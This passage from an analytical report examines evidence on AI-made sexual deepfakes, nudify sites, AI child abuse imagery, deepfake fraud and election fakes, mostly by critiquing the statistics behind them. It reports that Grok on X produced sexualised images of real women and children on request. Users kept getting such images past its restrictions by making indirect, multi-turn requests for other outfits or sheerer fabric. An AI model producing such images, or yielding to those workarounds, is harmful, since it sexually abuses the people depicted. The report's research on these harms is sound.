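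Several smaller errors affect all such counts, and the most common is treating unique visitors as people. Murphy (2023), in the Bloomberg article *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*, reported Graphika's figure as 24 million people. Unique visitors are counted separately for each site, so someone who tried five of the sites in September 2023 would count five times in such a sum.

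Visits are yet another unit, and they outnumber visitors. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025), an earlier study for the same institute, covered 31 sites with about 21 million monthly visits. The later figure of 40.1 million counts visitors, so the difference between the two does not measure growth. In the winter of 2025–26, the ten largest sites alone had more visits than all 181 sites had visitors.

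A list of sites may also contain the same service several times. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026), a newer study for Graphika, describes 20 Facebook pages that advertised ten web addresses with slightly different spellings, all leading to identical sites. Some operators use an innocent-looking address that redirects visitors to the real service, so one customer may register at two addresses within seconds.

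The visitor numbers are estimates. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue took them from SimilarWeb, which models traffic instead of observing all of it, and advises readers to treat them as a guide to scale. SimilarWeb had no data for 21 of the 181 sites, and leaving those out raises the average to about 251,000 visitors per site.

Even an accurate visitor count would include journalists, researchers and people who looked and left. Just over half of the visits to the ten largest sites were direct, which usually means that the person typed the address or had saved it. This suggests that many visitors return regularly, but links opened from private messages can also be recorded as direct, so the share of regular customers may be lower.

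Measuring the trend reliably would require settling on one list of sites and one definition at the start, merging addresses that lead to the same service, and reporting new sites separately from growth at old ones. Without these steps, the three counts show only that nudify sites have drawn millions of visitors a month since at least 2023. There is no good evidence that their audience doubled in the past year.

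### Sora as a test of mass adoption

Nudify sites attract people with one purpose. Sora's phone app was a test of whether a much larger public wanted to make fabricated video at all, because it removed most of the usual reasons not to. It came from the best-known AI company, was free to try and needed no skill.

People downloaded OpenAI's app about 3.3 million times in November 2025 and about 1.1 million times in February 2026. OpenAI announced in March that it would close the app and did so in April.

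Monthly downloads count newcomers, so some decline after a launch is normal, and most developers would be pleased with 1.1 million new users in a month. Daily use is more informative. The app peaked at around a million daily users, but more than three times that many people downloaded it in November alone, so most of them cannot have been using it every day. Even if all the daily users had been American adults, they would have made up only about 0.4% of that group.

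The closure is weaker evidence of low demand than it seems. Generating video takes far more computing than generating text or pictures, so a company may drop a popular video app because each clip costs it money. The numbers do show that most people who tried Sora did not go on to make videos daily, even though access was easy.

Rival generators remained available after the Sora app closed, so making AI videos did not become harder. But use of the remaining tools is more difficult to measure. Sora had one purpose, so its downloads were a fair guide to interest in AI video. Someone who makes a clip with a feature inside a chatbot or photo editor appears in the statistics as a user of the chatbot or editor. Downloads of dedicated apps could therefore fall while the number of videos rises.

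Surveys can get around this by asking people what they have made, whichever program they used. They are most useful when they separate video from still images, videos of oneself from videos of others, and "ever" from "in the past month". Someone who once animated a grandparent's portrait should be counted as having tried the technology, but not as a regular maker.

Small percentages in surveys need care. Suppose that 2% of adults made an AI video last month, and that 2% of everyone else ticks the wrong box through haste or because they count an ordinary filter as AI. The survey will then report about 4%, and half of that will be error. For something as rare as daily use of Sora at its peak, mistaken answers could outnumber true ones by five to one. Surveys about sexual fakes have a further problem, because people have a reason to lie about their involvement.

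### Steady, sudden or in waves

The number of available tools has jumped after the release of capable models, as the number of "Celebrity" models did after Flux came out, and it rarely falls much afterwards.

Casual use comes in waves, as the sudden popularity of Zao and Reface and the seven-month life of Sora's app show. The wave at Grok was the fastest and involved abuse from the beginning. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, after X had restricted the feature.

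Those requests were for still images, and the count is surely incomplete. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak. At that rate, it would have taken Grok less than three days to produce as many images as there were recorded requests in five months. Either the peak was very short, the keyword search missed many requests, or both.

Use of dedicated nudify sites looks steadier than either of these, at least over the six months for which anyone has tracked the same ten sites. Novelty seems to matter less there, probably because customers want a particular picture of a particular person and keep returning to whichever site provides it. Individual sites, however, gain and lose customers quickly.

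The month in which a researcher counts users can matter as much as the method. A survey or traffic count from November 2025, when interest in Sora peaked, or from January 2026, during the Grok scandal, would suggest that everyone was about to start making fakes. One from a few months later could suggest that the fashion had passed, even though more people than ever knew how easy fakes were to make.

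## Judging the effect on sexual abuse and harassment

In 2019, someone who wanted a fake sexual video of a colleague could rarely get one. The software took skill to run and needed hundreds of pictures of her, and commissioning one meant telling a stranger about it. Most people who went to this trouble were hobbyists, and they mostly faked actresses and singers.

Nudify sites removed nearly all of these obstacles. The main remaining restraints are that most people don't want to make fake nude images and that some who do fear the consequences.

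### From celebrities to private people

On the message board that Cui and colleagues studied, requests for fakes of private people outnumbered requests for fakes of celebrities nearly three to one. These requests are a better guide to demand than the fakes posted on older forums and marketplaces, because they come from people who can't make fakes themselves and are asking for the ones they want. On the older sites, makers chose what to publish, and famous faces brought them more attention.

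The researchers used software to sort celebrities from private people, and counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. The software correctly sorted 88 of the 100 images they had labelled by hand. If it misclassified both groups at the same rate, the true share of private people among the targets would be about 58% instead of the reported 55.8%, so these errors don't undermine the finding.

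Fakes of private people are also harder to notice. Fifty celebrities accounted for 38% of all celebrity items, and fakes of one celebrity turned up in 38 separate threads, whereas fakes of private people rarely left the thread where they first appeared. Researchers who sample popular sites will therefore miss these fakes, and the people depicted often will too.

A private person targeted this way may be a stranger to the requester. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected 109,972 posts about such fakes from more than 30 platforms between December 2025 and March 2026. In its wider sample, 45 posts identified the target as "my girlfriend" and 30 as "my ex". Some users asked for fakes of their sisters or cousins, and one wanted pictures of a teacher to get her fired. But these 75 posts can't show how common such targets are, because most requesters don't say who the person is.

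Counts of identified victims are better evidence. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the national tip line for child sexual exploitation. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that more than 275 direct victims of AI-made abuse imagery came to light in 2024 and 2025, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of nearly 90 schools in 28 countries where students had made sexual fakes of classmates since 2023. The count includes at least 600 victims, and one North American case allegedly involved more than 60.

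Both counts overrepresent culprits who are close to the victim. Victims soon find out about a picture that circulates in their school, but usually not about one in a stranger's private collection. The cases prove that classmates make fakes in many countries, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all fakes classmates make.

### What people report in surveys

Surveys can reach people who never appear in police files or on message boards. They still miss fakes that the victim hasn't discovered and fakes that the maker won't admit to.

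The largest survey of adults is in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, by Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024). Rebecca Umbach, a researcher at Google, is also the first author of *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026), which reports a survey in three countries. Euronews (2026) reported on a United Nations study of women in public-facing roles. The main source on young people is *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by Thorn, a US organisation that works against the sexual exploitation of children.

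| Survey | People asked | What the question covered | Said it had happened to them | Said they had done it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | Over 16,000 people in 10 countries | "Deepfake pornography" | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Later Umbach survey, in *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* | Adults in 3 countries | Creating, distributing or threatening to distribute sexual AI images | Not given | 3.2% |
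| UN study, in Euronews | Over 640 women in 119 countries, in late 2025 | "Deepfakes or manipulated imagery" | 6% | Not given |
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 | "Deepfake nudes" | 6% of teens | 2% of all |

The share of adults who admit to this abuse seems to have risen from 1.8% to 3.2%, but the two surveys covered different sets of countries. The later figure also includes people who only passed an image on or made a threat, so it does not measure only those who made images. A further 18.0% said they had viewed such imagery, probably including many who looked at fakes of celebrities and have no interest in making fakes of anyone.

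Older kinds of image abuse still appear to be far more common than AI fakes. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) found only three studies of people photographed or filmed in intimate situations without their consent, which put the share of victims at 10.7% to 33.2%. It found even less research on fakes. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but the difference in rates is large enough to suggest that, among adults, hidden or misused cameras have so far done more of this harm than AI has.

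The 6% in the UN study comes from women whose work puts them in public view, so it doesn't represent women in general. "Manipulated imagery" can also include pictures that were edited without AI or that aren't sexual.

Thorn's 6% figure for teenagers is the most striking number for minors, and 10% of teenagers in the same survey said they personally knew a victim. Only 31% of the teenagers had heard the term "deepfake nudes", so most relied on whatever explanation the questionnaire gave. The often-repeated finding that young makers discover these tools through app stores, search engines and social media is based on about 24 people, 2% of the 1,200 surveyed.

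Thorn has since surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17, in November and December 2025, for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). The report defines deepfake nudes as "AI-generated or digitally altered" images or videos of a real person, which includes crude cut-and-paste edits. Thorn's summary gives no separate figure for deepfake nudes. The share of teenagers counted as having had a sexual interaction online rose from 34% to 45% when Thorn added deepfake nudes, extortion and the sharing of nude pictures to a definition that had covered only sexual messages and requests for pictures.

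### Why people make them

The posts that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue read suggest that requesters had several motives, often more than one at once, including wanting sexual pictures of a particular woman and wanting to hurt her. One asked for a fake nude to leak into a woman's group chat, saying that she was ruining a friend's life and that it would be funny to do it while she was unstable. Makers on the message board mostly work for free, though a few advertise paid work, and other users admiringly call them "wizards".

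The institute concludes that power and control drive this abuse more than sexual desire does. The cases it describes fit that conclusion, but its word counts support it less strongly. Three common slurs for women appeared in at most 860 of 36,203 posts from three platforms, or about 2%. People who post requests in public also probably care more about humiliation than those who use a website alone, whom nobody can observe.

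Flynn et al. (2025) interviewed 10 people in Australia who had made or shared sexual deepfakes, and 15 victims, partly to learn how perpetrators justify and minimise what they do. Perpetrators commonly treat it as a joke, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site that covered the later Umbach survey. In the institute's material, a user justified nudifying a picture by arguing that it can't be illegal because the naked version doesn't exist.

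Easier tools probably matter most for people who make fake nudes as a joke. A man who wanted revenge in 2019 could already get it in other ways, such as by sharing real photographs, and might have paid a seller for a fake. Someone who thinks a fake nude of a classmate would be funny is unlikely to spend a week learning to make one, but may well make one if it takes only a minute.

### Harm without belief

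A sexual fake can do harm even when everyone who sees it knows it is false. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth* reports that 84% of the teenagers surveyed called such images harmful. Their most common reasons were emotional distress (30%), damage to reputation (29%) and deception (26%). But 16% thought the images were "not real" and therefore not a serious problem.

That minority has the facts right but draws the wrong conclusion. A fake nude shows someone sexually to other people without her consent, and the victim learns that somebody she may sit next to every day wanted to see or display her that way. Viewers can share the picture, comment on it or remember it when they next meet her without believing it is real. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* argues that such an image triggers existing habits of shaming women for sex, which lead to ostracism and silence and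 have no equivalent for men.

Eaton et al. (2025) list harms reported by victims of image-based sexual abuse, including depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, job loss and social isolation. Much of that evidence comes from people whose real images were shared, so it shows which harms fakes may cause but not how often they cause them. Victims disclose the abuse so rarely that the damage is hard to measure. In Thorn's survey, 62% of young people said they would tell a parent, but only 34% of victims had done so.

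Blackmail also works without anyone believing the image is real. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender made a fake one and threatened to spread it. The child knows the picture is fake but can't be sure that classmates will know or care.

Adults mostly share the teenagers' view, with reservations. In *‘It’s still abuse’*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) asked 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States to judge hypothetical cases. Their judgments varied with who the target was, how the maker knew them and what the maker did with the image. People may therefore see a fake as less serious if the maker keeps it private than if he posts it, though he could post it at any time.

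### What happened on X

The closest thing to an experiment on the effect of easier access took place on X, where the chatbot Grok gained the ability to edit pictures in December 2025. Anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to change her clothes, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that a maker used to have to find a tool, get hold of a picture and upload it, generate the fake in private, and publish it somewhere else. With Grok on X, one public reply did all four. Nudify sites had already made the technical part easy, but Grok added an audience that included the victim and removed the need to leave a platform that people were already using.

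Most of the 428,000 requests that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found were made in the two weeks or so up to 11 January, an average of at least 15,000 a day. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January and added a block on undressing edits on 14 January. Requests averaged about 1,200 a day in February and 500 a day in March.

Publicity could also have caused both the rise and the fall, so they don't prove that easy access causes abuse or that closing it off stops it. The institute counted 3,307 news items and posts about fake intimate imagery in December and 18,510 in January. Every article about the scandal told readers that the feature existed, and some readers must have tried it to see whether it worked. Once the story was no longer news, fewer people would have tried it even if X had changed nothing.

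The peak seems to have ended by 11 January, before the block of 14 January, so the block can't have caused the first part of the fall, though the paywall of 9 January could have. Requests then more than halved between February and March. Both restrictions date from January, so this later fall looks more like the result of fading interest or of people learning that Grok would refuse.

A better test would compare requests from X's subscribers and non-subscribers, because the paywall applied only to non-subscribers while the publicity reached everyone. If requests from non-subscribers fell much faster between 9 and 14 January, the paywall was probably the reason. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

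The number of requests is also a poor guide to the number of sexualised images. Grok refused some requests, and the institute's search included edits that weren't sexual, such as dressing a woman in a niqab. But the search probably missed a lot, since Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still producing the images, though the institute thought it appeared to have stopped. X had declined the researchers' application for data, so they used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March 2026, well after both restrictions. They collected about 2 million conversations and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. Software flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised pictures of real people made on request, and a researcher checked each one and confirmed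 1,526. That is 3.05% of the 50,041, or 2.94% after leaving out 57 requests from users who seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves.

Many of the successful requests were indirect. Users asked for a different outfit, a more transparent fabric or another pose, sometimes over several turns. A filter that looks for explicit words would let most of these requests through.

The 3% figure doesn't show how well the restrictions worked. The sample contains only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so it leaves out requests that Grok refused outright. No one took a comparable sample in December, so the share before the restrictions could have been much higher or the same.

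The study's 1,526 cases came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. The software classified about 23% of the people targeted as private individuals, but its classifications of people's public roles matched human judgment only 52% of the time. Its finding that 81% of targets presented as women is much more reliable, because it identified gender presentation correctly in 99.5% of the cases the researchers checked.

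### Videos of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records 3,443 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. An earlier IWF release, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), gave 3,440, and both numbers circulate.

The number of AI videos that analysts found rose more than 260-fold, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443, but that ratio is unstable because it starts from so few videos. Finding another 13 in 2024 would have halved it. The count of 3,443 is more reliable, and is about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the others.

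While AI-made videos multiplied, the number of AI-made still images fell by about a third, from 6,994 in 2024 to 4,586 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The 2024 figure is the charity's two-year total of 15,036 minus all 2025 items and the 13 videos from 2024. Images and videos together rose by only 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

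The simplest explanation is that people who had been making still images switched to video when they could. Several open-weight video generators came out in 2025, and the IWF's analysts say offenders started using them immediately and may have shifted their efforts from images to video, though the charity doesn't record such shifts.

That would be the performance effect, not the access effect. The analysts' observations support it, since they describe makers with the latest models, powerful hardware and "complex workflows that can take months to master". But they also describe websites that need no skill and produce an abusive video from one photograph of a child. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) says that single applications now do what used to take several tools. The count doesn't separate skilled makers from unskilled ones, and one prolific maker can account for hundreds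 of files.

### Other reasons for reports to rise

Reports of abuse can increase because there is more abuse, people look harder for it, reporting rules change or victims learn where to go. Any of these could have contributed to the rise in reports linked to generative AI received by NCMEC's tip line, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. They concerned what NCMEC calls "potential CSAM within AI training datasets" and contained nothing investigators could act on. Amazon sent 380,000 of them in the first half of the year. According to an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Amazon said that all 380,000 were matches with known imagery of real victims, found while scanning material for training its models, and that none was AI-generated.

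Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* traces the confusion to the reporting form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI". A company that found old abuse imagery in its training data ticked the same box as a company whose users were making new imagery. American companies already had to report such material when they found it. The change was that AI developers had started to search enormous collections.

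Of the remaining reports, more than 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse imagery, and more than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it by uploading a file and typing instructions. Together these make up about 2.5% of the headline total. At least 145,000 more involved people using AI on an existing abuse file without typed instructions, and for 133,000 NCMEC couldn't tell how anyone had used AI. NCMEC didn't publish the same breakdown for 2024 alongside these figures, so even the smaller numbers can't be used to identify a trend.

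Counts can also be too low. NCMEC's staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, but the companies that sent them in had labelled only about 11,000. Detection may get worse as the fakes improve. The IWF says its analysts often recognise a video as synthetic only because they know the child from earlier imagery.

Better detection is a weak explanation for the rise in AI videos found by the IWF. The same analysts were searching for stills and videos, so if they had become better at finding AI material, the count of stills should have risen too. They might have turned their attention to video during 2025, and the charity says its totals depend on where its staff look. But that shift would have to be extreme to raise the count from 13 to 3,443.

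Greater awareness is a stronger alternative explanation for the rise in reports that children make themselves. The IWF and Childline, a British counselling service, run a helpline where under-18s can ask for the removal of sexual images of themselves. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) says that 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026 included imagery the child believed to be fake.

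The form has let children flag suspected fakes only since 2025, and "faked" includes ordinary editing. The service is also growing overall. CEOP Education's *IWF Annual Report 2025* gives 1,894 reports of all kinds in 2025, up 66% on the year before. If the total grew by another 66% in 2026 and the share of suspected fakes stayed at 21%, there would be about 330 such reports in the first half of the year. The actual number was about 90 higher. More fakes could explain the extra reports, but so could the Grok scandal, which broke in January and would have taught many children that such fakes exist and that they could complain.

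### How much easier access explains

The evidence is strongest on who can become a target. The message board's videos show private people more often than its images do, and differences between websites can't explain this because both come from the same site and the same weeks. Cui and colleagues attribute 36.4% of the celebrity images, but only 18.2% of the images of private people, to one popular image generator for which hobbyists have made many add-on models of famous women. They attribute 61.0% of the celebrity videos and 70.7% of the videos of private people to a single open-weight generator. This pattern supports their explanation that one photograph is now enough to make a video.

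It is less clear how many people became abusers because the tools got easier to use. The rush of requests on X is the best evidence that some did, since thousands of people a day did in public what they could already have done on a nudify site. But X also let them get the victim's attention, and they got the idea from press coverage. Some may also have been regular customers of nudify sites who had found a free alternative.

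Estimating the growth in victims would require asking comparable samples the same question before and after the tools changed. Umbach and colleagues' 2024 survey could be the baseline if someone repeated it in the same ten countries with the same wording.

Many people still rely on others to make their fakes, even though the apps are cheap and simple. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments on an anonymous message board and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. They link 56.3% of the cases where a newcomer started making fakes to users they call educators, who write guides, answer questions and help when the software fails. The percentage is presumably based on few people, because nearly everyone on the board posts anonymously and only 391 users gave a name. It also doesn't prove that the teaching caused the change, since someone who has already decided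 to make fakes will look for a teacher.

In early 2026, people on the board that Cui and colleagues studied were still asking strangers for fakes, though a website could have produced one in seconds. Some wanted better quality than the websites offer, some didn't want to pay, and others, judging by what they wrote, wanted an audience.

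## Judging the effect on fraud and political deception

The usual argument that wider access leads to more deception is that if more people can make fake videos, there will be more of them, more people will see one, more will believe one, and more will lose money or vote on false information. Each step sounds plausible, but people rarely test the steps separately in public discussion.

Total harm is the product of the number of makers, the fakes each one produces, the people each fake reaches, the share who believe it, and the damage per believer. Ten times as many makers will do ten times as much harm only if the other four numbers stay the same. Viewers have limited time, so if there are ten times as many political clips, each might reach a tenth as many people. Fraudsters also need a bank account to receive the money, and without one they earn nothing, even with a perfect fake.

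### Recorded video, live calls and cloned voices

Recorded video suits fraud aimed at many people. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes fake investment clubs that win trust with AI-made videos of celebrities and chief executives. The maker can throw away failed attempts and use one good clip on thousands of victims, and nobody expects to be able to ask the celebrity questions.

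In a live face swap, software replaces the fraudster's face with someone else's during a video call. This lets him answer the victim's questions, but at 25 frames a second the software has only 40 milliseconds to redraw each frame, and he can't redo one that goes wrong. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance fraud that had taken about $46 million. The fraudsters posed as attractive women in written messages and used live face swaps when a victim asked for a video call.

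The FBI also reports suspected fakes in online job interviews, in which the applicant's lips don't match the voice or a cough can be heard but not seen. Victims of AI-related employment fraud reported losing almost $13 million in 2025. The bureau thinks many of these applicants want access to the employer's computer network more than money.

Fraudsters can impersonate someone by voice alone, without video. *Deepfake It 'til You Make It*, a study by Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, reports that many services can copy a voice from a few seconds of recording, and that decent quality costs as little as $5 a month. The study dates the first fraud that used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive to 2019, when making a convincing fake video still took a specialist.

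### How Arup lost $25 million

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, asking for help with a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call and saw what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Reassured, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud about a week later, after checking with head office.

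Everyone on the call except the employee was fake. Police said the fraudsters had probably downloaded videos of the executives in advance and used AI to add fake voices. The employee gave a short self-introduction, but the figures on the screen mostly gave instructions and then ended the meeting. The fraudsters followed up with messages, emails and one-to-one calls.

According to the police, the group meeting was a recording, although people often cite the case as proof that live deepfakes work. The fraudsters avoided the hardest technical problem, faking live interaction, by staging a meeting in which senior people talked and a junior person listened.

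The fake video only overcame the employee's suspicion. As in older frauds, the fraudsters still had to find someone with the power to make large payments, learn which colleagues that person would recognise, invent a reason for secrecy and have five bank accounts ready. Police didn't say which software the fraudsters used. Arup's chief information officer later told the World Economic Forum that he had made a live fake of himself with free software in about 45 minutes, though that doesn't show that it would have fooled a colleague.

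### What the FBI counted

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million. According to PPC Land, a trade site for the advertising industry, analysts applied the AI label only when the person complaining mentioned AI.

| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | All complaints | Losses mentioning AI | All losses | AI share of losses |
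|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 72,984 | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 24,768 | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | 47,794 | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | 626 | 23,159 | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 24,688 | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
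| All complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

These figures cover any use of AI that a victim noticed or suspected, including chatbots that write messages, so none of them measures fabricated video on its own. The report gives a separate figure for only one kind of fake, the "distress" call in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million that way, about half a percent of the AI total.

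The $893 million therefore overestimates losses to fabricated video, but it may underestimate losses to AI, because many victims don't know what they saw. An FBI operation that contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 found that 78% didn't yet know they were being defrauded, let alone how. The bureau takes the gap between the $632 million of AI-related investment losses and the $8.65 billion total as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved, but it could equally mean that most of these frauds didn't use AI.

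The FBI uses the term "business email compromise" for frauds like the one at Arup, in which someone impersonates a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Losses from these frauds rose only about 11% between 2022, when the FBI recorded $2.74 billion, and 2025, while losses from all internet crime doubled. They should have risen faster if cheap fakes of executives had made these frauds much easier. Even if victims recognised only one AI-assisted case in ten, AI would have played a part in about a tenth of the losses.

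The 135 cases cost an average of $224,000 each, compared with $123,000 for all frauds of this type. A few large thefts could explain the difference, and people may be more likely to mention AI after an elaborate fraud than after a forged invoice.

Total reported losses did not jump suddenly as video generators improved. They grew by 26% in 2025, compared with 33% in 2024 and 49% in 2022. The FBI has no AI figure for years before 2025, so the first real evidence of a trend will come with its report on 2026.

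### Contacts, a pretext and a way to move the money

Defrauding a company depends on knowing things about it. In July 2024, someone used a cloned voice to call a Ferrari executive and pose as the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. A better copy of Vigna's voice would not have supplied the answer. Sancho and colleagues also conclude that attacks on companies depend on such knowledge, and say they usually take long preparation and a search for the right employee.

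Frauds aimed at the general public require less knowledge of each victim but far more labour. The FBI attributes much cryptocurrency investment fraud to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the conversations with victims. Chatbots may matter more than video in these frauds because they do the most labour-intensive work. The report says chatbots let a fraudster produce thousands of different conversations quickly.

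After deceiving a victim, the thief still has to collect the money. About 74% of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, which is difficult to recover once it has left the victim's account. Ordinary transfers are much riskier for the thief when victims and banks act quickly. PPC Land reports that an FBI team tried to stop $1.16 billion in suspect transfers in 2025 and froze 58% of it.

The fake is cheap by comparison, and fraudsters mostly no longer need a criminal supplier to get one. Sancho and colleagues surveyed criminal forums in 2024 and found that some deepfake tools built for criminals had fallen out of use. By 2025, forum members were discussing how to use ordinary commercial and open-source programs instead. They still sold one another instructions, including a guide to passing the identity checks at financial companies and cryptocurrency exchanges.

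They also report that most of the criminal effort they saw targeted companies, whereas investment fraud caused by far the largest AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. Trend Micro sells security to companies, which may affect where its researchers look. It is also possible that criminals talk most about companies but make more money from individuals.

### From a joke about Biden to 78 election fakes

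In April 2020 an anonymous Twitter user with about 60,000 followers posted a short clip of Joe Biden sticking out his tongue. The user had animated it from a still photograph with the iPhone app Mug Life. Schulz reports that Donald Trump, then president, reposted the clip within an hour.

The post openly called the clip a fake, and the movements were too mechanical to fool many people. Schulz compared it to a caricature illustrating Trump's insult "Sloppy Joe." The clip was made with a phone app and reached a president's audience without anyone needing to believe it was real. Few people who make such clips will ever have an audience like Trump's.

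Schulz thought the apps were unlikely to affect the 2020 election and considered cheap fakes the larger problem. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tested a similar view in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They took every case in Wired magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections around the world. The cases included video, images and sound.

The researchers found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some candidates used AI openly in their own campaigns, for example, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid arrest. For each of the other 39, the researchers estimated that a similar fake made without AI, by a video editor, Photoshop expert or voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to show a hired actor and contain no AI.

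The method has two weaknesses. Journalists compiled the list, so it contains fakes that attracted attention and probably misses small local ones. The cost estimate also assumes that the maker can find a willing actor or editor. A campaign could do this more easily than a person with a grudge, who might also not want a witness.

### The 2026 midterms

By the American midterm elections of November 2026, video generators had improved greatly, and campaigns used them far more than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaign. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by 11 October 2026 the group had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI, with $137 million spent on them. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in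 the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later total.

These sums are what sponsors paid to show the ads, an average of about $620,000 per ad by October. They are a poor guide to what the ads cost to make or how much extra political advertising people saw. Without AI, the same campaigns would probably have spent most of the money on ordinary attack ads.

Some of the 220 ads aren't deepfakes and only replaced stock footage, such as a handshake, while others put words into an opponent's mouth. An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented speech about God and gender. PolitiFact reports that earlier in the year a national Republican committee showed a fabricated Talarico reading aloud posts he really had written.

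The share of AI-generated political ads that disclosed their use of AI fell from 48% of 33 ads in May (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*) to 31% of 164 by early September (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026) and 27% of 220 by October (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). If the project only added ads to its list, roughly one in six of those it added between September and October carried a disclaimer.

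The true disclosure rate is probably lower still. The researchers found ads by following news reports, watching for signs of AI themselves and searching for AI disclaimers, so they were much more likely to find an ad with a disclaimer than one with a subtle, unlabelled fake. For the same reason, the count of 220 is a minimum.

Republican sponsors accounted for 81% of the AI-generated ads and 88% of the spending on them, and Republicans suffered what strategists called bruising losses. Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes depicted most often, won his race. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the ads.

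An election result can't show that the ads had no effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them. Ordinary political ads have very small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 of them in 59 randomised experiments during the 2016 American campaign and found that the average ad moved voting intentions by less than one percentage point. An AI ad could work as well as the average ad without its effect being visible in a result. But the midterms do rule out the more alarming prediction that a party could win by flooding the airwaves with fakes of its opponents.

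The ads may also put some voters off. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he never said. But people may call an ad unacceptable without letting it affect their vote, and voters have long told pollsters that they dislike negative advertising.

### Whether video persuades more than text

Much of the concern about fabricated video assumes that seeing an event persuades people more than reading about it. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested this in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), with 7,609 Americans and 72 political clips. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the video, read a detailed transcript or see neither. People were more likely to believe an event had happened if they watched it than if they read the transcript.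 But the video changed their attitudes and intentions only slightly more than the transcript did.

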